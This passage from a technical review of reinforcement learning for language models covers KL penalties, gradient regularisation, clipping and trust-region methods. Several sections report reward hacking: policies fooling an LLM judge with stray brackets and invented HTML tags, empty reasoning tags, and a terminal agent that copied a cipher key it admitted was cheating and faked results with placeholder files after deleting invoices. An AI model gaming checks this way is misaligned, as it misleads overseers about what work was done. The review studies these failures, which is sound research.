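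The researchers first tried a constant KL penalty per token but could not find a coefficient that worked. When the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They instead designed a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL limit of 10 or 20 nats over the whole episode.

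With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long series of silent exchanges scored well. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. It used much of its budget on the first few replies, because an empty reply is unlikely in an ordinary conversation. After several empty replies, more of them became likely under the base model, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy used nearly all of its budget to move towards silence but could not make every reply empty.

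A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy restrict itself to a set of conversations that make up only one in 22,000 of those the base model produces. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy diverged more from the people who wrote the training text than from the base model that imitated them.

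They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy in each pair, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against base model | 11% | 4% |
| 10-nat policy against base model | 15% | 29% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 18% | 14% |

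More optimisation therefore made the teacher worse and simpler, even within fairly tight budgets. The comparison includes no policy trained without a budget, so it does not show how much harm the budgets prevented.

### Total KL and KL per token

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the same total KL budgets and trained the policies further. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget, although halving the average KL per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more like the base model. Once the policy had used part of its KL budget to establish the silent pattern, the longer episode gave it more time to collect reward from that pattern.

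Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend considering total KL. The total measures how unusual the whole response is under the reference, while the average per token can stay low even if a single high-KL decision determines everything after it. In a long response, such a decision would barely increase GRPO's per-token penalty.

A limit on total KL, however, can rule out harmless changes. A slight change of style that adds 0.01 nats per token comes to about 328 nats over a response of 32,768 tokens, so a limit strict enough to exclude a 20-nat change of direction would also exclude the change of style. Neither the total nor the per-token average shows whether the KL comes from many small differences or one decisive change, so it also helps to look at where in the response the KL occurs.

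### Limits of the argument

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a language model only loosely resembles it. Cohen and colleagues defend it as an idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that a problem with the ideal is a reason for concern about models that come closer to it. They acknowledge that their experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, because both Mixtral and the reinforcement learning were too weak.

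The experiment covers a single toy task and does not test one step of the argument. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple to describe because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it probably earned the most reward only because of how this task worked. The experiment does support the claim that a base model gives simple patterns unlike human behavior enough probability for reinforcement learning to find and amplify them with little KL divergence.

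The paper also describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, which is no longer accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recipes that dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, although others, including Kimi, kept it for stability. The theorem's limit on how much protection a penalty can offer still applies where developers use one.

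### A pessimistic imitator

To make the reference model more cautious under uncertainty, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three credible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. A policy with a finite KL from this imitator can never take that action.

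If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the person is then no greater than its KL from the imitator, so limiting the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the person. Developers can make the set large enough to include the correct hypothesis with any probability they choose, provided that it was among the original hypotheses. The paper describes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

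The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. An earlier result by Cohen and two other researchers shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over time, so requests become rare. There could still be many of them, since a probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and would lead to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

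Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out an important hypothesis. They also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system can surpass people.

### Penalising the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate without keeping it near a reference model. Their objective is

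E[r(x, y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The second term favours flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward. If similar responses have similar true quality, a proxy score that jumps between them must be wrong somewhere, so a sharp peak in reward is a likely sign of an exploit.

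The training code estimates the extra term by calculating the gradient twice, the second time after a small step in the direction of the first gradient. In one mathematics experiment, this increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

Ackermann and colleagues compared their method against training with a KL penalty and training with no regularisation, using Qwen2.5 models. The chat results are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other results are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

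| Task and source of reward | Model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
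| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The benefit of the KL penalty depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. With a language model as judge, the unregularised 1.5B policy fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9%, and the penalty prevented this collapse. In the unregularised runs, policies fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With a rule-based checker, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and reduced the smaller one's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

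The chat results also suggest that the penalty can do more than early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. Ackermann and colleagues stopped the chat runs early based on their win rates in training, and the runs with a penalty still did better than those without. However, the two teams used different models, algorithms and evaluations, and Ackermann and colleagues did not compare these runs at equal KL.

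Gradient regularisation did best in every row of the table, but the models were small, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the chat reward and judged the results. The theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could make reward hacking worse if an incorrect reward has a broad, flat maximum, although they did not observe this. Because the method doesn't limit distance from the base model, a policy could satisfy it without remaining predictor-like.

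## Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason under a training objective that included a KL penalty. Three open projects published in March 2025 built on its example but removed the penalty. Their developers argued that a checker is harder to over-optimise than a learned reward, that long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway, and that a reference model uses memory and computing time.

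### The reliability of the checker

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that rule-based rewards make the KL penalty unnecessary. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, but a rule-based checker's accuracy does not depend on how familiar the text is. They therefore assume a β of zero throughout. Their recipe brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs.

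In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an equally simple reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else. They argue that this design leaves no room for reward hacking. Their argument fits the results of Ackermann and colleagues, who found no benefit from the penalty with a rule-based checker.

The argument works best for problems with one short answer. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer was a + b + c.

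Tasks for agents need more complicated checks. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with a program testing the result. The team later had GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, review the 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76% because the checker was too weak and another 11% because the agent could already access the answer or the tests. Only 8% had no apparent problem.

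Ivison and colleagues had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. Training on the repaired set raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a collection of terminal tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%. They think the repairs made the model less likely to rely on shortcuts.

Even so, a light check of the trained model's test runs found two clear cases of reward hacking, both of which scored zero. In one, the model had to recover a cipher's key through cryptanalysis. It imported the key from the cipher's own code, described this as cheating in its chain of thought, and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the invoices it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the results by hand.

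*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a simpler exploit. The model sometimes received its reward with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra pairs of empty tags.

Rule-based checkers remove the errors that a learned reward makes on unfamiliar text, but a response can still pass the check without doing the task. A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps equally rewarded exploits and genuine solutions in the same proportions as the reference model. Fixing a weak checker therefore makes more sense than restoring the penalty.

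### The distance that long reasoning requires

RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model. Training on long chains of thought can change the model's distribution a great deal, so *DAPO* considers the KL penalty unnecessary and omits it.

When a policy moves far from the reference, a penalty resists the movement, but this is harmful only if the movement is what improves the answers.

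A KL penalty in the reward can discourage long responses. If the policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.001, lengthening a response from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 450 nats to the KL divergence and reduces the reward by 0.45. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the extra reasoning has to raise the chance of success by 45 percentage points to offset this reduction. GRPO's token-level penalty does not have this effect.

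DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became steadily longer during training even though it used GRPO's penalty. But its reference model changed every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep it close to a fixed model. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports training with a β of 0.04, but its responses were limited to 700 tokens, which is too short to test an argument about *DAPO*, which allowed 20,480.

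Some of the model's movement away from the pretrained model during training may not be useful. Standard GRPO divides the loss by response length, so if a wrong answer is ten times as long, each of its tokens is discouraged a tenth as much. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this bias favours long wrong answers. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it stops wrong answers from growing longer during training.

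DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already showed reasoning habits often credited to reinforcement learning. When given 500 mathematics questions, it sometimes wrote "wait" or "Aha!" and went back to check its work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did this more often, but responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. A policy may therefore need to move less from the base model than the growth in response length suggests.

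*DAPO* reports that its plain GRPO baseline scored 30% on AIME 2024 and that five successive changes raised the score to 50%. These changes concerned overlong responses, clipping, the weighting of tokens and the choice of prompts. Removing the KL penalty was not one of them, so the comparison does not show how much its removal contributed.

Some of those changes served purposes for which Ziegler and colleagues had used the penalty. For example, very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. *DAPO* addressed this by giving every token equal weight in the loss, so that bad patterns in long responses were discouraged as strongly as those in short ones.

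### Critical tokens

A KL penalty treats all departures from the reference model alike, whether or not they affect the answer. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) examines the effect of this on a model doing arithmetic with numbers longer than those in its pretraining data. The model works through the digits in a written scratchpad, and the result depends on a few tokens where it handles the first digits beyond the familiar length. If it gets any of these tokens wrong, the final answer is always wrong.

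*Ignore the KL Penalty!* argues for encouraging exploration on "critical tokens", the positions where the policy most needs to change. The pretrained model is much less certain about these tokens than about the rest of its output, so it is a poor guide for the policy there.

Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the right digit at one critical token, and the answer is correct whenever that digit is. Raising the probability to 0.95 produces a KL divergence of 1.34 nats. If a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.1, this change raises the expected reward by 0.75 points and adds a penalty of 0.13. The policy that maximises the penalised reward would choose the right digit more than 99.9% of the time. With a β of 1, it would do so only 40% of the time.

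A moderate penalty would mainly slow learning in this example. With a β of 0.1, the penalty cancels about 43% of the reward's gradient when the probability reaches 0.95, but much less at the start, when the policy is still close to the reference. The argument is also a better case for weakening the penalty at particular positions than for removing it everywhere. If the policy drifts by 0.02 nats at each of 200 other tokens, this adds 4 nats to the KL divergence without improving the answer, so penalizing those tokens would not reduce accuracy.

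### The cost of a second model

Computing a KL penalty requires keeping a copy of the reference model and running it on every response. Liu, Chen and colleagues, and separately Hu and colleagues, give the savings in memory and computation as a reason for removing the penalty.

Dropping the penalty saves a modest amount of memory and computation, because the reference model no longer has to be stored or run. A reference model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. Training a policy of the same size typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, because gradients and the optimiser's running averages must be stored as well as the weights. The reference therefore adds about an eighth to the memory needed. It also adds roughly a third to the computation for each update, because scoring with the reference takes one forward pass, while updating the policy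 takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

Updates often take less computation than generating responses. Ivison and colleagues typically used two groups of processors for training and six for generation, so a third more computation in training would add about 8% to the total.

The saving in developers' time may matter more. Hu and colleagues point out that removing the penalty leaves fewer settings to tune and less code to maintain. Developers who keep it have to choose β, a KL estimator and where to put the estimator, and Shah and colleagues found that a bad choice could make training collapse.

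Developers can still measure KL without penalising it. Lambert shows a run that trained the base version of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, directly with GRPO and a β of zero. Over about a million responses, the reward rose steadily while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert describes as healthy.

### Recipes since DeepSeek-R1

Later projects often adopted this change together with others. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, adopted *DAPO*'s token weighting and prompt selection as well as its removal of the penalty. By 2026 the practice had spread to large models built for agents. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement.

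| Date | Recipe | Reference model | β | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A recent checkpoint, replaced every 400 steps | Above 0 | Used GRPO with its penalty |
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | None | 0 | Long reasoning diverges from the initial model anyway |
| March 2025 | Hu and colleagues | None | 0 | Better results, less computation and less tuning |
| March 2025 | Liu, Chen and colleagues | None | 0 | A rule-based checker removes the concern about unfamiliar text |
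| April 2025 | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | The initial model, frozen | As low as 0.0001 | Training easily collapsed without a penalty |
| July 2025 | *UloRL* | None | 0 | Followed *DAPO* |
| 2026 | GLM-5, according to Lambert | None | 0 | Faster improvement |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | Disputed | Disputed | Sources conflict on whether Kimi uses a penalty |
| June 2026 | Ivison and colleagues | None | 0 | A small penalty lowered the reward |

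Sources disagree about whether Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept the KL penalty, and their claims cover more than one generation. Lambert cites Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 and says that the recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues, however, name Kimi as a recipe that kept the penalty for stability. Hu and colleagues also say that Kimi k1.5, an earlier model, uses KL regularisation, and contrast it with their own method.

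Moonshot may have removed the penalty after k1.5. The term "KL penalty" may also have different meanings across the sources, since a recipe can penalise distance from the latest sampling policy without anchoring to an earlier model.

### Runs with and without a penalty

Hu and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with KL in the reward, with KL in the loss, and with neither. The run with neither was the most stable and had the best average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and its responses grew the most in length. Removing KL from the loss gave a similar result with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model.

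They present these results as training curves, without a table of final scores. They also say that both forms of the penalty slowed training, so part of the gap may come from penalised runs that had not yet caught up.

In their main runs, they took exactly one policy update for each set of responses, so clipping never applied. Because β was also zero, nothing in the objective limited how far the policy could move from any earlier model. The main remaining limits were the learning rate and the length of the run, yet training was stable over about 1,200 steps for the 32-billion-parameter model.

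That model also improved outside its training tasks. Its score rose from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 55.1% to 74.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. Training without a penalty evidently had not erased the knowledge these tests measure. Multiple-choice scores are much weaker evidence of whether the model's writing still resembles its pretraining text.

*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared two positive values of β. Lowering it from 0.04 to 0.001 raised classification accuracy from 53.9% to 56.3% and accuracy on questions about images from 63.6% to 65.8%. Two other measures changed by less than a point, in opposite directions.

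The larger β also made training less stable. Responses suddenly became much longer and often nonsensical for about 200 steps. The k3 estimator in GRPO's loss may be one cause. If the reference gives a token 5,000 times the policy's probability, sampling that token produces a pull of about 200 at a β of 0.04, compared with 5 at a β of 0.001. Advantages are usually only 1 or 2, so a few of these rare tokens can cause very large updates.

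### The trade-off in TMax

Terminal agents are a harder test because each attempt can involve dozens of commands. Ivison and colleagues found that runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0). He doesn't say how large either effect was.

The other remedies help explain the result. Separate software systems generated the responses and trained the model, and they calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. For Qwen 3.5, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the largest differences. Sampling 32 responses per task instead of 8, with the same total batch size, also limited collapse. Fixing unreliable test environments could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train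 smoothly for 1,000.

None of these changes involved a reference model. They reduced errors in the updates, whereas a penalty can only pull the policy back after errors have moved it. Lambert adds that instability increased in attempts with more than 10 turns and did not occur in those with fewer than 5. He concludes that the main problem in such training is drift from the policy that generated the samples, not from the initial model. The final recipe limits this drift by ignoring tokens on which the current policy differs too much from the one that generated the samples.

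Trained without a KL penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With access to a terminal, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3% on AIME problems, which it was not trained on. The 27-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well within the margin of error.

These developers chose β based on reward, accuracy and stability. They could therefore drop a penalty even if it preserved the model's calibration or the variety of its responses, because neither earns any reward.

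### Where a penalty helped

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports trying the new practice of dropping the KL penalty and finding that training easily collapsed. A β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the cause may be specific to reasoning about space in images.

Such a small penalty has almost no effect on the optimum, since with a reward of 1, the optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The penalty must therefore have helped through its effect on individual updates. If the code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the pull toward the reference would match an advantage of 1 only when the reference gave a token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. The penalty would counteract training when an ordinary token's probability had fallen almost to zero, but would have little effect on most other changes.

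Shah and colleagues also found that a small penalty prevented instability when the samples came from an older policy. This agrees with the first half of TMax's result, which also used asynchronous training. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with a language model as judge, the penalty helped for a different reason, by keeping the policy from exploiting the judge.

A small KL penalty can be useful in training reasoning models even if it doesn't keep the policy close to its pretrained distribution. Whether developers need one seems to depend on how noisy the updates are and how easily the policy can exploit flaws in the reward.

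### Closed models

The recipes in the table come from developers who describe their training openly. Many open recipes omit the KL penalty, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI or other closed laboratories use one now. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 concealed key technical details. OpenAI did disclose the KL penalty in InstructGPT, but that was a 2022 model trained with a learned reward, so it doesn't show what the company does now either.

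## Clipping and trust regions as limits on each update

Recipes without a reference penalty usually still limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the latest samples. The most common limit is clipping, which comes from PPO. Newer methods try to fix two problems with clipping. It treats rare and common tokens very differently, and it works poorly when the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

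### The clipped objective

Let w be a token's importance ratio, its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. For each token, PPO maximises

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage, "clip" keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. If A is positive, the expression stops growing once w passes 1 + ε, so the token's gradient becomes zero. If A is negative, the gradient becomes zero once w falls below 1 − ε. In every other case the gradient remains. If earlier updates have halved the probability of a token from a good response, for example, later ones can still restore it.

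GRPO averages the same expression over a group of G responses to one question, using the group's own scores to calculate each advantage Aᵢ:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( wᵢ,ₜ · Aᵢ, clip(wᵢ,ₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. A recipe with a reference penalty subtracts it from J.

Even with clipping, a token's probability ratio can leave the clipping range. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a new batch, so clipping has no effect yet and one large step can push a ratio well past 1 + ε. A ratio can also keep changing after clipping removes its token's gradient, because gradients from other tokens change the shared parameters.

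### Rare and common tokens

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a good response had a probability of 0.01 when it was sampled. Clipping removes its gradient once its probability rises above 0.012. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which a probability can't reach. In a bad response, the gradient disappears once the rare token falls below 0.008 or the common one falls below 0.72. Clipping therefore lets the common token's probability fall by 0.18 but lets the rare token's rise by only 0.002.

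*DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, a change known as clip-higher. The rare token can then reach 0.0128. If every round of sampling and updating took it to the limit, it would need 16 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 at the old limit. Lambert says the purpose is to encourage exploration, since tokens the policy is starting to favour can gain probability faster.

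Raising the upper clipping limit may not be enough on its own. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model and removed clipping only for tokens sampled with a probability below 0.1. Removing both limits for these tokens made learning much faster. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's entropy high but brought little improvement. Removing only the lower limit gave a fast start, followed by a decline as entropy collapsed.

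*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes the same fault in GRPO. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often begin a new line of reasoning, but the base model rarely produced them. Their probability ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates (up to 15). Clip-higher helped less in this setting.

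The MiniMax team therefore developed CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), which caps the importance ratio but keeps the gradient. Each token contributes

min(w, 1 + ε_high) · A · ∇ln π

with the capped ratio treated as a fixed number. Suppose a token in a good response has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, so that w is 5. PPO gives it no gradient. CISPO with a cap of 1.28 would go on raising it with a weight of 1.28, and would do so at any higher probability too. *MiniMax-M1* accordingly describes CISPO as abandoning the trust region. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO matched *DAPO*'s score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports using it again for the company's later models.

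### Clipping whole responses

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that because the reward applies to a whole response, the ratio should too. A token's ratio comes from a single sample at that position, so it is a noisy correction, and the noise builds up over a long response. Their team at Alibaba had seen GRPO runs collapse and fail to recover, even after they went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings.

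Their method, GSPO, uses the ratio

s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

where π_old is the policy that sampled the response. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The team clipped it at 0.9997 and 1.0004, and a response outside the limit loses the gradient for all its tokens.

These limits apply to an average, so they are looser than they look. A response of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as likely before it reaches the upper limit, and one of 32,768 tokens about 490,000 times as likely. In the shorter response, a single token can use up the whole allowance if its probability rises by about half and the others stay the same. But if one token becomes ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, s doesn't change. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) makes both objections: GSPO discards well-behaved tokens along with the rest of a response, and it can miss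 large local shifts that cancel out.

GSPO trained stably on mixture-of-experts models, the case it was designed for. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In one such Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, so token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of experts. GSPO trained without this workaround and reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

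The benefit may come from clipping alone. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the importance weights from a close variant of GSPO and obtained almost the same learning curves. Removing the weights should change little when most of them are within a fraction of a percent of 1.

### Mismatched engines and stale samples

As in TMax, the sampling engine, which generates responses, and the training engine, which calculates gradients, often assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) traces the difference to rounding error, which in a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

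The average difference in token probability between the training and inference engines is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found differences of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, where one engine assigns a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. In early MiniMax-M1 runs, the mismatch kept the reward from growing. The correlation between the two engines' probabilities was about 0.9. Computing the output layer at higher precision raised it to about 0.99 and allowed training to proceed.

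Samples also become stale when generation and training overlap. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes pausing unfinished responses whenever a batch reached its token budget. The updated policy then continued them, so one response could contain tokens from several versions of the policy. This method made generation about 2.5 times as fast.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes staleness, which grows with each update, from the numerical gap between the training and inference engines, which stays roughly fixed. The Ring-1T team, however, derived conditions under which this gap grows by at least a constant factor at every step, and saw it increase rapidly under ordinary GRPO.

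The full importance ratio is a product of two parts:

π_new(trainer) / π_old(sampler) = [π_new(trainer) / π_old(trainer)] · [π_old(trainer) / π_old(sampler)]

The full ratio is the product of two parts, one reflecting the updates and the other the mismatch between the sampling and training engines. If the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.002 with the same weights, the full ratio is already 2 before any update. Many systems clip only the part that reflects the updates, which starts at 1 and doesn't include the mismatch.

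### Dropping mismatched tokens

IcePop, the method used for Ring-1T, applies ordinary clipping to the first part of this product and filters tokens by the second, the mismatch ratio. It drops a token from the update if this ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, and otherwise multiplies the token's gradient by the ratio. For example, a token with probability 0.001 in the sampling engine and 0.002 in the training engine stays in the update with a weight of 2, but it would be dropped if its probability in the training engine were 0.006.

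Truncated importance sampling, the alternative to IcePop, caps large ratios and keeps the tokens. In a test on a smaller model from the same family, IcePop outperformed this method on AIME 2025 and improved the starting score of 63% by more than 14%. On Ring-1T itself, gradients and the mismatch between engines grew quickly under GRPO, and IcePop largely stopped this growth. These runs had no reference penalty. *InftyThink+* (2026) also reports much better stability after switching from GRPO to IcePop for long reasoning.

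According to Lambert, GLM-5 uses IcePop, and Kimi K3 uses a similar rule that drops tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval. A log scale can treat increases and decreases evenly. For example, an interval from −ln 2 to ln 2 would allow a probability to double or halve.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that corrections of this kind adjust a token's probability given the text before it, but not the probability of that earlier text. *Beyond Precision* reports that these corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse, and proposes changing the learning-rate schedule instead.

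### Measuring the shift in probability

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio w with an estimate of total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The average of |w − 1| over sampled tokens is twice the total variation, so PPO's clipping test amounts to estimating total variation from one sample. This estimate can be very inaccurate for a rare token. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability but gives a ratio of 0.81, which standard clipping allows.

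Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) usually compares only the probabilities that the current policy and the sampler give the sampled token. It drops the token's gradient if the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold δ and the update would move them further apart. The table compares the resulting limits at δ = 0.15 with those of clip-higher.

| Probability when sampled | Clip-higher (0.8 to 1.28) | DPPO (δ = 0.15) |
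|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.000128 | 0 to 0.1501 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should eventually get nearly all of them right, and DPPO did. CISPO, an uncapped version of CISPO, and a method that clipped relative to probabilities recalculated by the training engine all collapsed as the mismatch between engines grew. DPPO also collapsed when the researchers changed it to use those recalculated probabilities. They conclude that the limit must be measured from the distribution that produced the samples. This also saves about a quarter of the training compute, because the training engine no longer has to recalculate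 the old probabilities.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the damage. Starting from the uncapped method, they blocked only updates that discouraged a token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, stabilised training, but raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. They suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability may corrupt what the model has learned.

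DPPO also remained stable in five larger experiments, where GRPO with clip-higher and CISPO were sometimes unstable. But *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms. The results on CISPO may differ because MiniMax fixed most of its engine mismatch separately, whereas the small-model test left it in place.

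The theory behind trust regions offers little help in choosing δ. Qi and colleagues prove that a new policy π improves on the sampler μ by at least

L(π) − 2ξT(T − 1) · D²

where L is the improvement estimated from the sampler's responses, ξ the largest possible reward, T the maximum length and D the largest total variation at any token. With a maximum reward of 1, a length of 1,000 and a D of 0.15, the subtracted term is about 45,000. The guarantee is then empty, since no improvement can exceed 1. A second bound, based on average divergence, is tighter for long responses, but the case for DPPO rests mainly on its experiments.

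### Pulling tokens back

A dropped token stays where it is unless other updates move it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's cut-off with a smooth penalty that can push the token back. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), maximises

w · A − (|A| / 2δ) · μ · (w − 1)²

for each token, where μ is the token's probability under the sampler. In effect, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1 − d/δ when the update moves the token away from the sampler and by 1 + d/δ when it moves the token back, where d is the absolute change in probability.

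Suppose δ is 0.15 and a token in a good response had a probability of 0.3 when sampled. Once its probability rises to 0.375, its gradient has half its normal strength, and at 0.45 it has none. At 0.6 the gradient has full strength in the opposite direction and pushes the probability back down. DPPO would leave the probability at 0.6.

Without the factor μ in the penalty, the formula becomes that of an earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), whose penalty depends on the ratio and can become very large for low-probability tokens. Such tokens are common enough for this to matter. In one Qwen3 model, 7.8% of sampled tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

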